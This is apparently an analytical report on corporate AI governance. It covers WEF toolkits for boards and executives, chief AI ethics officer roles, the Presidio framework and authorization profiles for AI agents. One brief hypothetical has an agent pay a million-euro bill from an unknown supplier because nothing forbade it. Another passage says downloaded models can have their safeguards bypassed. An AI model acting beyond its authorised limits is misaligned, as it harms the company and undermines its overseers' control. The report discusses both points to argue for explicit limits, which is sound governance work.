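Suppose a bank in the European Union is testing an AI system that scores personal loan applications. Last year, the bank's old scorecard approved 14,000 of 20,000 applicants, and 560 of those approved (4%) defaulted within 12 months. In a pilot with 20,000 similar applicants, the new system approved 12,000, and 360 of those approved (3%) defaulted within 12 months. Management asks the board's risk committee to approve the system for all personal loans.

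The committee takes its questions from the operations and governance modules:

| Question | Management's first answer | Why the committee should ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new process outperform the old one, and by what measure? | Yes. Defaults fell from 4% to 3%. | The system also approved fewer loans. |
| How will we avoid bias? | The system never sees an applicant's sex or nationality. | Other data, such as a postcode or job title, may reveal them, and nobody has reported a test. |
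| What part do people play in each decision? | A loan officer signs off on every one. | The officers may simply accept the score. |
| Does the process comply with EU data protection law? | Yes. | The answer may depend on what the officers do. |
| How much transparency do we need? | The model is too complex to explain, but it is very accurate. | Nobody has tried a simpler one. |
| Can customers ask for a review? | They can use the complaints desk. | The desk may have no power to change a decision. |
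| What performance would be unacceptable, and what is the fallback plan? | We will monitor the system closely. | The answer contains no figure and no plan. |

Directors can judge the answers with the toolkit's SCEPTIC test, which covers specificity, candour, evidence, planning, thoroughness, involvement (real-world experience) and consistency. "We will monitor the system closely" is not specific enough to pass, and the answer on bias lacks evidence.

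Any lender can reduce its default rate by turning away more applicants, so the committee should question the answer on defaults too, although its precision and data make it harder to fault. The committee should ask how the old scorecard would have done if it had been equally strict. To find out, the bank can take last year's 14,000 borrowers, pick the 12,000 with the best scores on the old scorecard and count the defaults. If 360 of them defaulted, the bank could get the same result by raising the old scorecard's pass mark. If 420 did, the new system prevents about 60 defaults a year and may be worth having.

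The committee should also find out how often loan officers disagree with the system. If they overturned only 16 of its 8,000 refusals, their signatures may be a formality. The bank could also have officers assess a sample of applications without seeing the scores. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, in which case stricter data protection rules apply. Management's "yes" on data protection could therefore be wrong, and the committee should ask for the legal reasoning behind it.

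On transparency, the World Economic Forum gives the example of a European financial institution that found its algorithms too complex to explain and switched to simpler ones. It lost some predictive power, but its employees trusted the results more and bias became easier to detect. The Forum doesn't name the institution or give figures, so directors can't tell from the example how much accuracy a bank should expect to lose. The committee can ask management to measure the loss using the bank's own data. Most directors would probably accept a simpler model if it led to only ten more defaults a year.

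The committee should withhold approval until it has these figures and the approval rates for different groups of applicants. It should also agree on the default rate at which the bank would return to the old scorecard, and on which executive would make that decision. The toolkit's list of follow-up actions does not include delaying approval.

As with the procurement checklists, the questions work best for someone who already knows the subject. A director with no experience of lending might well have accepted the fall in defaults. But a bank's board usually includes people who understand credit, and it has more power over its executives than a small city has over a software company. The board would soon dismiss an executive who told the risk committee that the figures were "proprietary".

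### The toolkit for executives

Senior executives soon asked for their own version, and in January 2022 the Forum published the AI C-Suite Toolkit, named for executives whose titles begin with "chief". Contributors came from the business school INSEAD, Best Practice AI, Deloitte, PwC and the Forum's affiliated centre in Turkey, according to the World Economic Forum's *C-Suite Toolkit Helps Executives Navigate the Artificial Intelligence Landscape* (2022).

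The toolkit for executives mainly adds advice on carrying out a strategy, a task directors can leave to others. Executives use it to assess how advanced their company's use of AI is, what is holding it back, where AI teams should sit in the organisation and why AI projects fail. It also has questions about sustainability and industrial AI.

In *Artificial intelligence*, an article introducing the toolkit, Sarkar and Evgeniou (2022) explain why AI can change a company's costs. When software makes decisions, a largely fixed cost replaces one that grows with the amount of work, such as the wages of people who assess loans. A lender could then handle twice as many applications without doubling its staff, but an error in the software would also affect twice as many people.

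They also argue that for a subject this complex, asking the right questions can matter at least as much as finding the right answers. This argument suits directors better than executives, because a director can ask where the training data came from, but the executive in charge of data has to know the answer.

The executive toolkit urged organisations to pilot it and share what they learned. The Forum had itself arranged pilots of the procurement guidelines and revised the text afterwards.

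### The guidelines for companies that buy AI

In June 2023 the World Economic Forum turned to private buyers with *Adopting AI Responsibly*, which it wrote with GEP, a company that sells procurement software and consulting. The Forum's project page, *Commercial Procurement of AI-based Solutions*, describes the problem as companies installing AI separately in different systems, often through teams with little expertise.

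The guidelines help a company assess a possible purchase under five headings: business strategy; commercial strategy; data strategy; ethics and sustainability; and governance, risk and compliance. The purchasing department coordinates the work. The guidelines are more practical than the board toolkit for someone choosing between suppliers, and they give more weight to commercial aims than the government toolkit does. But the World Economic Forum describes them as "directional, not prescriptive", so companies still have to set their own minimum standards.

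GEP led the task force and drafted the text with contributions from more than 25 companies, including BP, Dell, Hitachi and Huawei. Consulting.us' *GEP and WEF release guidelines for responsible AI in procurement* (2023) puts the number at over 40, including firms that took part in workshops and interviews.

Sellers of AI were among the participants. CUJO AI's *Helping Businesses Adopt AI Responsibly* lists the company's head of sales as a contributor. GEP also had a commercial interest in the advice that purchasing departments should coordinate AI projects, because those departments are its customers. The advice is still reasonable, since a purchasing department is more likely than any single team to notice that the company is about to buy several similar chatbots.

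### Was the board toolkit too general?

An early review, Forbes' *The World Economic Forum Jumps On The Artificial Intelligence Bandwagon* (2020), found the toolkit "high level". The columnist, who had read only the overview and the ethics section, thought this was right for directors, whose oversight is broad but shallow. The main complaint was that the toolkit inaccurately credited AI's recent progress to systems that learn, when the columnist considered cloud computing the real breakthrough. This was a little unfair, as the same passage also credits faster processors and cloud computing.

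The columnist also joked about how many ethics codes already exist, since everyone seems to want their own. The toolkit would add many more, because it calls for every company to write one. If each bank defines fairness for itself, customers and regulators will find it hard to compare banks.

A document like this benefits from being general because company law differs between countries, and an insurer and a lift manufacturer face different risks. A long list of technical requirements might also tempt directors to do management's job. Broad questions can work well if the board insists on detailed answers, as the bank example shows.

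A board can ask all the toolkit's questions, accept vague answers and still record in its minutes that it has discussed AI. The Forum seems to have recognised the need for more specific material. Firth-Butterfield said at the launch that versions for particular industries would follow, probably starting with health care and retail, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches toolkit to help corporate boards build AI-first companies* (2020).

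### Who has used it

Directors on some boards piloted the toolkit before its launch, but the Forum's account of the pilots does not name any companies or describe any decision that changed.

The clearest support from a directors' institute came from the AICD in Australia. Its *Does your board have an ethical AI toolkit?* (2020) recommended the toolkit to members two months after the launch, and it also published Firth-Butterfield's article *Directors, are you up to speed on the ethics of AI?*. Since the AICD had helped to make the toolkit, its support is weaker evidence than a recommendation from an uninvolved institute would be. In 2024 the AICD published its own guide to AI governance with the University of Technology Sydney.

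At least one later guide for boards, a white paper from the compliance company Speeki, cites the Forum's toolkit as a source and also draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems. This shows the toolkit was still in circulation after the standard came out in 2023, but not that any board acted on it.

Many other guides give similar advice. *Navigating the AI Frontier*, from the Belgian directors' institute GUBERNA, recommends that boards ask probing questions to make up for knowing less than management. Touhill's *Discussion Guide for Board Decisions on AI* (2026) helps American directors weigh the risks and opportunities of AI investments.

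Lists of questions for directors were already common when the Forum wrote its own, so the Forum can't be credited with the whole style of guidance. Touhill's guide belongs to the fifth edition of a handbook on cyber risk from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), the main American directors' body, and the Internet Security Alliance. The Forum's risk module recommends the 2017 edition of that handbook.

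### What boards do now

Large American companies now disclose much more about their boards' oversight of AI. The accounting firm EY examined filings from Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. *The Board's Quarterly AI Question Set* quotes its figures:

| What companies disclosed | A year earlier | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight of AI | 16% | 48% |
| A committee responsible for AI | 11% | 40% |
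| AI expertise among directors' skills | 26% | 44% |
| AI education for the board | Not given | 12% |

These figures measure what companies wrote in their filings, and some boards may have overseen AI for years before their companies mentioned it there. The largest companies are also unlikely to be typical.

NACD's *Director Essentials* reports that in 2023, 95% of directors expected AI to affect their business within a year, but only 28% said their boards discussed it regularly. In NACD's 2025 survey of public companies, 211 respondents answered a question about the kinds of AI oversight their boards had carried out, and well over half of the boards had set aside time for AI at full meetings. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, and directors who answer such surveys may be more interested in governance than those who don't.

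Investors have also begun to ask about AI governance. CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension fund, includes a question in its *Toolbox Engagement Questions* (2024) about whether a board has enough expertise, or access to outside advice, to challenge management on AI. At Netflix's 2024 annual meeting, about 43% of votes supported a union federation's proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines.

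Many investors also follow the voting advice of firms called proxy advisers. One of the two largest, Glass Lewis, added AI to its American guidelines for 2025. It would not normally advise voting against directors over AI, but might do so if poor oversight had caused material harm to shareholders. The threat is fairly mild, though directors dislike having shareholders vote against them even when they keep their seats.

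Court decisions on board oversight have been mixed. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had used its product to break into many of its customers' systems. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, but the full board had not discussed it for about two years before the attack. The judge thought this did not amount to bad faith. He also noted that successful oversight claims had typically involved breaches of law rather than ordinary business risks.

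By that reasoning, directors are more exposed if a lending system breaks discrimination law than if a shop's AI orders too many coats. Laws such as the EU AI Act therefore increase the pressure on boards by turning more AI failures into legal breaches. UKTN's *Augment, don't replace* (2026) notes that the Act ties its obligations to access to the European market.

### The toolkit or the pressure?

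The timing suggests that outside pressure and the spread of AI changed boards much more than the toolkit did. The Forum published the toolkit in January 2020, and more than three years later only 28% of directors in NACD's survey regularly discussed AI. Disclosure grew rapidly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when nearly every large company began to consider how to use generative AI, and after investors and legislators had started to ask questions.

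Banks had an even earlier reason to act, because Federal Reserve guidance from 2011 made their boards ultimately responsible for the risks from statistical models. An American bank that asked hard questions about a lending system in 2021 may only have been doing what its supervisor expected.

The toolkit could still have had some indirect influence. Accenture, IBM and Latham & Watkins all advise large companies, and their staff may have used what they learned from the project with clients. This influence would be slow and hard to trace. But consultants had many other reasons to advise boards on AI after 2022. *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* (Henderson and Smith, 2026), by two EY specialists, recommends building AI into existing oversight, and KPMG's *AI governance principles for boards* (2026) also offers directors a guide.

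Legal and investor pressure could also explain the pattern in the EY figures. Naming a committee is quick, easy for investors to check and useful in court if something goes wrong. Directors need much longer to learn enough to challenge management, and only 12% of the companies reported any AI education for them. The Forum's knowledge assessment, in which directors admit what they don't understand before they question anyone else, would be most useful to the other 88%, unless those companies already educate their directors without disclosing it.

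## Chief Values Officers and chief AI ethics officers

Boards depend on executives to tell them when an AI system is causing trouble, and one suggestion is to make this somebody's main job. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who later led the Forum's AI projects, proposed a Chief Values Officer, a senior executive responsible for keeping a company's technology in line with its stated values. The chief AI ethics officer is a better-known version. Both roles are still rare, whereas chief AI officers, whose main job is to get more out of AI, have quickly become more common.

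### Who proposed the Chief Values Officer

The earliest documented proposal for a Chief Values Officer is in IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a draft set of recommendations on AI and ethics published in December 2016. *Ethically Aligned Design* argued that technology leaders gave engineers little or no direction on which human values a system should respect. It cited "the idea of a Chief Values Officer created by Kay Firth-Butterfield" as a model for a new kind of leader.

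This credit isn't independent, because Firth-Butterfield was vice-chair of the IEEE initiative and chaired its drafting committee. The document cites a lecture she gave in Cambridge on 22 January 2016 about the Ethics Advisory Panel at Lucid, the Texas AI company where she worked. The university's record of the lecture, Firth-Butterfield (2016), *Lucid AI's Ethics Advisory Panel*, lists her as the panel's "Chief Officer".

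She may have coined the title without being the first to think of the job. The same IEEE document describes a design method from the academic Sarah Spiekermann, in which a dedicated chief officer can help executives and engineers identify values. Spiekermann's book on the method came out in 2015. Others soon described similar roles, such as the "chief ethics officer" in USC Viterbi's *A New Type of CEO?* (2018), who would strengthen the useful branches of a technology and prune the harmful ones.

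The second edition of the recommendations, in IEEE's *Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design*, says that Firth-Butterfield "first suggested" the role. She had joined the Forum by then, and the text lists her Forum job beside her name, which makes the role look more like a Forum idea than it was. A disclaimer says the recommendations are the opinions of committee members, not IEEE's position.

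The Forum seems to have given this kind of idea a platform without adopting the Chief Values Officer role. In 2021 it published an article on its website by two outside authors that argues for chief AI ethics officers but doesn't mention Chief Values Officers. A 2024 Forum white paper on human values in AI recommends neither post, although Firth-Butterfield sat on the council behind it.

### What the officer would do

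IEEE says a Chief Values Officer should help engineering teams consider values and give them methods for doing so. It doesn't specify whom the officer reports to or whether the officer can stop a product.

The recommendation also became more cautious over time. The second edition called the post "a promising way" to get values onto the agenda. The later wording, reproduced in IEEE's *Roles regarding ethics should have leadership capacity*, is "one potential way". All versions warn companies not to leave ethics to the officer, because everyone on a project has to act responsibly.

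Lucid is a more detailed example of how such a post might work. The company was commercializing Cyc, an AI system in development since 1984, and its chief executive, Michael Stewart, wanted to make sure the technology did no harm. Lucid's ethics panel had its own budget, and its chief officer answered to the chairman of the board instead of the chief executive, according to Elektor's *Ethics Advisory Panel Guides AI into the World* (2016). The panel existed before the company settled its sales strategy, so it could comment on which customers to seek.

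But the separate reporting line may have meant very little. Havens's *The importance of human innovation in A.I. ethics* and an event page from the discussion group London Futurists both list Stewart as Lucid's founder, chairman and chief executive. If so, Firth-Butterfield would have answered to him either way.

Lucid's other arrangements were probably more useful. Havens reports that someone from Firth-Butterfield's office sat on every core product team, and that the panel was to advise on key decisions such as how customers would use the software. Stewart still had the final decision. To make such an officer more independent, a company could have them report to an outside director and let them delay a launch until the board had discussed it.

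Firth-Butterfield now uses a different title for the Lucid job. In The Innovator's *The Case For Appointing A Chief AI Ethics Officer* (2024), she writes that she became the world's first chief AI ethics officer in 2014, and she used the same title when recalling the job offer in a Boston Consulting Group podcast. The two titles therefore seem to come from the same job.

### One launch, five opinions

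The two posts are easiest to tell apart when the people who hold them disagree. Suppose a company is about to launch an AI tutor in its maths app for children. The old tutor misunderstood 12% of spoken answers from all children. The new one misunderstands 4% from children who speak English at home and 10% from those who don't. The app also has a "streak" counter that resets to zero if a child misses a day. The counter involves no AI, but it keeps children coming back, and the company has promised parents not to try to maximise screen time.

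| Post | Main question | Advice on the launch | Usual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Is the AI useful? | Launch now, because the new tutor is better for every child | Runs the AI programme |
| Compliance officer | Is it legal? | Launch after updating the privacy notice | Can often hold up a product that would break the law |
| Chief AI ethics officer | Is the AI fair, safe and explainable? | Wait until the gap between the two groups is smaller | Varies, and is often only advisory |
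| Chief Values Officer | Does the product fit the company's stated values? | Launch, but remove the streak counter | Advisory, in IEEE's description |
| Ethics board | What would a group with varied expertise recommend? | Launch with an option to type answers, and review the results after a term | Usually advisory |

Each of these opinions has some merit. Waiting would make the tutor fairer, but it would leave the children who don't speak English at home with a worse tutor in the meantime. The ethics board's suggestion might be the best compromise, because typing the answer avoids most of the problem.

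An AI ethics officer could reasonably consider the streak counter outside their remit, which is one reason a company might prefer a values officer. In Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers* (2025), Frank Buytendijk of the research firm Gartner similarly argues for a wider "digital ethics" post, because AI is only one of the technologies that raise ethical problems. But a wider post needs wider expertise, and a values officer might spot the broken promise to parents and miss the difference in error rates.

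In practice, one company's "head of responsible AI" may do the same work as another's compliance officer, so the job description matters more than the title.

### The 2021 article on the Forum's website

The fullest argument for the AI ethics post on the Forum's website comes from Minevich and Rossi, in *Why you should hire a chief AI ethics officer* (2021). Their officer would turn a company's principles into everyday practice, advise the chief executive and the board on unintended risks, help the company comply with regulations, and make sure developers have the right tools and training. They set out five requirements:

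- **Multi-disciplinary knowledge:** AI technology, ethics, social science, technology law and business strategy
- **Effective and inclusive governance:** an AI ethics board that the officer leads, with members from every division and real decision-making power
- **Strategic differentiation and business value:** an understanding of what ethics costs and how it can help the company compete
- **Public communication and advocacy:** the ability to explain the issues and persuade people inside and outside the company
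- **Company-wide engagement:** contributions from all business units, because no one person or team can do all of this

Only some of these requirements are skills. The second and fifth, an ethics board with power and cooperation from other departments, depend mostly on the chief executive, so hiring a brilliant candidate is not enough to meet them.

Mark Minevich was a senior adviser to BCG, and Francesca Rossi led AI ethics at IBM. The article cites both companies as employers that already had such a post, and both sell advice on AI. Rossi had also served on the IEEE drafting committee that Firth-Butterfield chaired. The article quotes IEEE's call for senior people to put ethical design into practice, but omits the Chief Values Officer that IEEE recommends in its next paragraph.

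According to a notice under the article, the views are the author's and not the Forum's. Computer Weekly nevertheless wrote four years later that the Forum had "called for" chief AI ethics officers. The mistake is understandable, since the article carries the Forum's logo and mentions a report by one of the Forum's expert councils on training people for the role. The Forum's white papers also carry disclaimers, but they are stronger evidence of its position than an article on its website.

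### Is one senior owner the answer?

The case for appointing a chief values officer or chief AI ethics officer assumes that nobody already handles conflicts over values, that one senior person could, and that the company would let that person win some arguments.

Most companies probably have someone who handles AI ethics, but often as a sideline and without enough time, expertise or authority. Isabella Grandi of the IT company NTT Data told Computer Weekly that ethical oversight usually falls to someone in data governance or legal who has limited influence. In a survey for Dastra, which sells data protection software, 51% of organisations saw AI compliance as a job for the data protection officer. Brandon Purcell of the research firm Forrester pointed out that this officer may not know how to question a supplier about a model's training and testing.

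A single executive probably can't solve the problem. In *My take on chief ethics officers*, Bowles argues that giving one enlightened executive the responsibility doesn't scale and makes real debate within the company less likely. Buytendijk worries that everyone else will assume ethical decisions are now the officer's job. In the maths app company, an engineer who notices the 10% error rate might say nothing, assuming the ethics officer will catch it.

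Bowles would rather start by appointing product and design ethicists close to where teams make decisions. A chief ethics officer could then organise and protect them, if the post came with some budget, authority and a serious part in updating the company's values. Lucid described a similar structure, and Minevich and Rossi also want every business unit involved, so the two sides disagree more about whom to hire first than about the final structure. Bowles's order seems better, because an ethicist on a product team can do useful work before there is a chief, but a chief working alone can follow only a few products.

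Supporters also cite business results. In The Innovator, Firth-Butterfield and Steve Mills, BCG's chief AI ethics officer, point to research by BCG and MIT in which companies with responsible AI programmes reported fewer and less severe failures and more value from AI. But well-run companies may be more likely both to set up such a programme and to avoid failures. The research also covers whole programmes, so it can't show that appointing a chief officer helps.

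The assumption about power is the weakest of the three. Ryan Mangan, founder of the technology company EfficientEther, told Computer Weekly that the title could be "just another mid-tier badge" without a senior position and "real veto power". Gopinath Polavarapu of the software company Jaggaer thought the officer should be able to pause a model and should report to the chief executive, the risk committee or the board. Purcell asked for somewhat less: a rank of at least vice-president, involvement from the start of each project and a say in whether it goes ahead.

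Buytendijk advises against giving the officer a veto, because project managers who fear losing control won't bring their dilemmas forward. He wants the officer to chair an advisory board instead. He says the advisory boards he has spoken to report that their companies essentially never ignore their advice. That doesn't prove the boards have influence, since they may avoid giving advice the company would reject. Axon's chief executive announced plans for armed drones after the company's ethics board had advised against them.

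A mixed arrangement could meet most of these objections. The officer would only advise on ordinary projects, so managers would have little to fear from asking for advice. But the officer could suspend a small class of high-risk projects until the chief executive or the board decided in writing. The officer would still sometimes be overruled, but the company could not deny that someone had objected.

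Even a powerful officer may lose the post when a company's priorities change. Twitter laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team during wider layoffs in early 2023, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. These cuts affected teams rather than a chief officer's post, but they show how easily a company can cut ethics staff when it wants to save money or move faster.

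Under EU law, a company can't dismiss data protection officers for doing their job, and they report to the highest level of management. No comparable law protects a chief AI ethics officer. Companies that give AI ethics to the data protection officer may therefore end up with someone who knows less about AI but can object with less risk of being dismissed. A board could give an ethics officer similar protection by requiring its own approval for a dismissal.

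### How common the posts are

Reliable counts of chief AI ethics officers are hard to find, partly because titles vary. In 2021 Minevich and Rossi named BCG, Salesforce, IBM and Microsoft as companies with someone in the role, under various titles. In 2024 Firth-Butterfield wrote in The Innovator that "far too few" organisations had appointed such an officer, while Mills expected the post to become standard very quickly.

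That had not happened a year later. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that 79% of executives considered AI ethics important to their company's approach to AI, but that the role had not become common outside large technology vendors. Mangan called a dedicated AI ethics officer a "unicorn".

Some of the work has continued under other names. Purcell said companies tend to avoid the word "ethics" because people disagree about what is right, both across cultures and within the same country. Many prefer "responsible AI" or "AI governance". American job advertisements on LinkedIn for "responsible AI use architects" were up 10% in April 2025 from a year earlier, though the percentage doesn't show how many jobs there were. Computer Weekly also notes that such architects are too junior to have much influence and often hear about new projects too late.

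The role of chief AI officer has spread much more widely. The number of companies with a head of AI almost tripled in the five years to 2024, according to LinkedIn figures in The Innovator. An IBM survey in 2025 found that 26% of organisations had a chief AI officer, up from 11% two years earlier. Many of these executives mainly look for new products and savings, so the figures don't show a growing interest in ethics. Chief AI officers can also point to money earned, which is harder for an ethics officer whose best work may be preventing a scandal.

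The US government also requires federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. The Biden administration introduced the requirement in a March 2024 memorandum "to ensure accountability, leadership, and oversight". The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the requirement, with more emphasis on adopting AI quickly. The officers now have to promote AI and help manage its risks. They can waive some of the required safeguards for a high-impact system, such as one that helps decide who gets a benefit, if they explain their reasons in writing.

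This gives federal chief AI officers the formal authority that most AI ethics officers lack, but also a conflict of interest. The White House judges them partly on how fast their agency adopts AI, so they may be tempted to waive a safeguard that causes delay. Agencies are not also required to appoint an AI ethics officer who could object.

### The 2024 paper on value alignment

The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) addresses the same problem as the Chief Values Officer role but focuses on procedures. "Value alignment" here means making an AI system behave in ways that fit human values, such as fairness and privacy, along with laws and social norms. Firth-Butterfield and Rossi both served on the council that produced the paper, along with people from Google and the AI company Cohere.

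It asks organisations to turn each value into something they can check, and to document every step so that others can inspect it. In its example of a credit-scoring system, the value of fairness leads to a norm of non-discrimination, and then to specific requirements: training data from varied groups of people, audits for bias, and a measure of how outcomes differ between groups. The lender keeps reviewing the results after launch.

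The paper also asks organisations to:

- consult the people a system will affect, from the planning stage onwards
- train staff and write the chosen values into company policy
- combine internal reviews with independent audits, and report the results
- set "red lines" that a system must never cross, and arrange for people to step in if it does

The paper suggests the ISO/IEC 42001 standard as one way to organise this work, which is useful because much of the paper is very general. For instance, the World Economic Forum asks how much bias a system can have and still be certified as fair, but doesn't suggest a figure or a way to choose one.

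The paper calls ethical review boards essential and says that the people who design, develop and deploy AI are responsible for enforcing its red lines. It doesn't propose a senior executive to coordinate them, which leaves it unclear who decides when two values conflict. To check whether its new tutor treats children equally, the maths app company would have to ask families what language they speak at home, which some parents would consider an invasion of privacy. The paper tells organisations to identify and prioritise the right values for each system, but the company would still have to decide who makes that choice.

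## From the AI Governance Alliance to guidance on AI agents

The Forum developed its early AI guidance one project at a time, usually with a government or company that had agreed to try it. Since 2021 it has increasingly worked through large standing alliances, and it now writes mostly for companies.

### Three names in five years

The Forum launched the Global AI Action Alliance in January 2021 with more than 100 organisations, according to *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed trustworthy AI adoption* (2021). Its most concrete project was probably a certification scheme that the Responsible AI Institute, an American non-profit, developed with the alliance and a research institute at the University of Toronto. It assesses individual AI systems, such as a bank's lending model, for problems like bias and poor explainability. The scheme is more ambitious than AFNOR's facial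 recognition audit, which doesn't assess the algorithm.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed the Forum's priorities. *Breaking Down Barriers* (World Economic Forum, 2023) reports that the Forum held a meeting on generative AI with the non-profit AI Commons in San Francisco from 26 to 28 April 2023. More than 100 people took part. The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two leading researchers who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI could become.

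The meeting led to the World Economic Forum's *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023), named after the former army base that housed the San Francisco centre. Of the 30 recommendations, 16 are about developing and releasing AI, five about open innovation and international cooperation, and nine about social progress. Most are very broad, such as the one on building trust between people and AI. Recommendation 13 is much stronger, calling for step-by-step reviews of AI models before and after release, like those for new medicines, overseen by an independent auditor or international agency. It adds that governments could use certification or licensing.

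The Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance that June. It had three working groups, on safe systems, responsible uses and regulation, with IBM and Accenture as "knowledge partners", according to TUM's *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*.

The Forum renamed the AI Governance Alliance the AI Global Alliance between September 2025 and May 2026. It doesn't appear to have given a reason, and the Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* applies the new name back to 2023. The most likely explanation is that governance has become a smaller part of the work. Of the seven tracks in the Forum's *AI Global Alliance*, one covers regulation and another covers technical safeguards for advanced AI. The other five cover industry, competitiveness, energy, companies built around AI, and recognition for successful uses of AI.

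The alliance's size is also unclear. One page on its website gives 603 members from more than 500 organisations, and another gives over 1,200 individual members from more than 600. The Forum may have updated the pages at different times.

### The Presidio framework: who should do what

The alliance published its first three papers during the Davos meeting in January 2024. One was about how companies can get value from generative AI, and another about international governance. The third, the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), is an attempt to settle who is responsible for making a generative model safe.

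Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on a model from an AI company. The AI company is the model's creator, the travel company is its adapter, and a customer who books a hotel is an application user. Someone who types directly into the AI company's own chatbot is a model user. The framework highlights six safeguards:

| Who is responsible | Stage | Highlighted safeguards | Weaknesses |
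|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Building | Red teaming (trying to make the model misbehave); training on human feedback | Red teams can miss unknown risks; feedback can add new biases |
| Creator | Release | Documentation; limits on use | Creators may want to protect trade secrets; good tools and standard licences are lacking |
| Adapter | Adaptation | Monitoring for declining performance; watermarks that identify AI output | People can remove a watermark or paraphrase the text |
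| Model user or application user | Use | None | Users depend on the earlier safeguards |

The framework's main advice is to "shift left", a software term for dealing with problems as early as possible. If a model has learned somebody's home address, every company that adapts the model has to stop it from revealing the address, and any of them could fail. The model's creator could have removed the address before training. Removing it later may mean retraining the model, which can be very expensive.

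This is sound advice, but it depends on the creator. Better documentation from creators would help vendors like those in the FactSheet study who couldn't describe their training data. The framework gives creators reasons to provide it, such as greater trust, but doesn't require them to.

The framework also explains how a creator loses control as a model becomes more open. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and track how people use it. Once people can download the model, they may be able to bypass its safeguards, and the creator will struggle to monitor how they use it. But outsiders can examine an open model much more thoroughly. The framework doesn't recommend a level of openness.

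The paper promised a fuller list of safeguards and a checklist for applying them, but neither appears in the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports*.

### The 2025 playbook

The alliance's broadest guidance for companies is the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), which it wrote with Accenture. It makes nine recommendations, which it calls "plays":

1. Make responsible AI part of the company's long-term strategy.
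2. Manage data well enough that people can trust and share it.
3. Prepare for changes in technology and regulation.
4. Appoint leaders for AI governance and reward them for doing it well.
5. Manage risks systematically and in context.
6. Be open about AI practices and incidents.
7. Design products responsibly by default.
8. Use technology to monitor AI and enforce the rules.
9. Teach staff about AI and help them move into new roles.

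Each play has separate actions for companies and governments. The fourth play fills a gap in the Forum's paper on value alignment, which did not make clear who should coordinate the work. The playbook recommends having a senior leader whose main responsibility is AI governance and keeping the people who check AI systems separate from those who build them.

The playbook's case for all this rests partly on a survey by Accenture and Stanford University, which sorted companies into four stages:

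| Stage | What the company has | 2024 (1,000 companies) | 2025 (1,500 companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occasional efforts with no system | 8% | 14% |
| 2 | A strategy, but little practice | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | Systematic measures, but little anticipation of new risks | 14% | 19% |
| 4 | A complete programme that anticipates risks | 0% | Under 1% |

The Forum emphasises that 81% of companies were still in the first two stages in 2025. The table also shows more companies at both stage 1 and stage 3 than a year earlier, but this is weak evidence of progress or decline because it may only reflect the larger sample. Surprisingly, 32% of Latin American companies were in the top two stages, compared with 14% of North American ones, although the survey covered only 104 companies in Latin America. The playbook warns that companies tend to overestimate their own maturity.

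Its case studies suggest that companies mostly look outside the Forum for guidance, and none credits a Forum document. The software company Workday matched its controls to NIST's risk framework, Telefónica built on its existing privacy programme, and Infosys applies the strictest AI laws to its operations worldwide.

The playbook also acknowledges the limits of voluntary guidance like its own. After describing a voluntary code for AI developers from the G7 group of rich democracies, it concludes that "commitments to voluntary frameworks alone are insufficient" to make companies transparent and accountable. It suggests adding standardised reports and outside evidence, such as certification.

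### What an AI agent is allowed to do

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can act on a wrong answer, for example by moving money. The Forum and the consultancy Capgemini have published three reports on agents: a primer in December 2024, a paper on evaluation in November 2025 and a playbook in May 2026.

The second of these, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), helps companies classify agents and match oversight to risk. It compares a robot vacuum cleaner with a personal assistant. The vacuum cleaner navigates on its own but has permission to do very little. The assistant may be able to read its owner's messages and act in their name, so it needs much more scrutiny.

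The third, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written record of what one agent may do in one job. Duet (2026) argues in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* that companies need to set such limits explicitly because agents lack the unstated ones that people follow. For example, an agent might pay a million-euro bill from an unknown supplier because nobody had forbidden it, which a new accounts clerk would probably not do.

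Developers already publish "model cards" and "system cards" that describe what an AI system can do and how they tested it. An ACAP adds what a particular company has authorised the agent to do. A company that uses the same agent to pay invoices and to sort job applications needs two ACAPs.

### An agent that pays supplier invoices

Suppose a furniture maker receives 2,000 invoices a month. Under the 2026 playbook, the company should first ask whether it needs an agent. If an invoice matches an order and a delivery exactly, ordinary software can pay it. An agent is more useful for invoices that don't match, such as one that covers two partial deliveries and quotes the wrong order number.

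If the company goes ahead, it could fill in the seven sections like this:

| ACAP section | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Pays for goods that the company has ordered and received. The head of accounts payable owns the deployment. |
| B. Operating context | Reads the invoice inbox, orders and delivery records. Uses the accounting system and the bank's payment service. Handles suppliers in Germany and Poland. |
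| C. Authority and consequential events | May pay up to €2,000 to an account already on file. Needs a person's approval for larger sums or unclear matches. May never add a supplier or change bank details. |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The payment system blocks anything over the limit without approval. The agent's login can't edit supplier records. Staff can stop the agent at once. |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Must catch all 50 fake and all 50 duplicate invoices in a test of 1,000. The limit can rise to €5,000 only after three months without a wrong payment and a new test. |
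| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Records the documents, approvals and reasons behind each payment. Alerts staff to unusual patterns. Logs every error and every change to the agent. |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | The head of accounts payable and a separate risk owner both sign. They review the agent every three months and whenever its model, tools or authority changes. |

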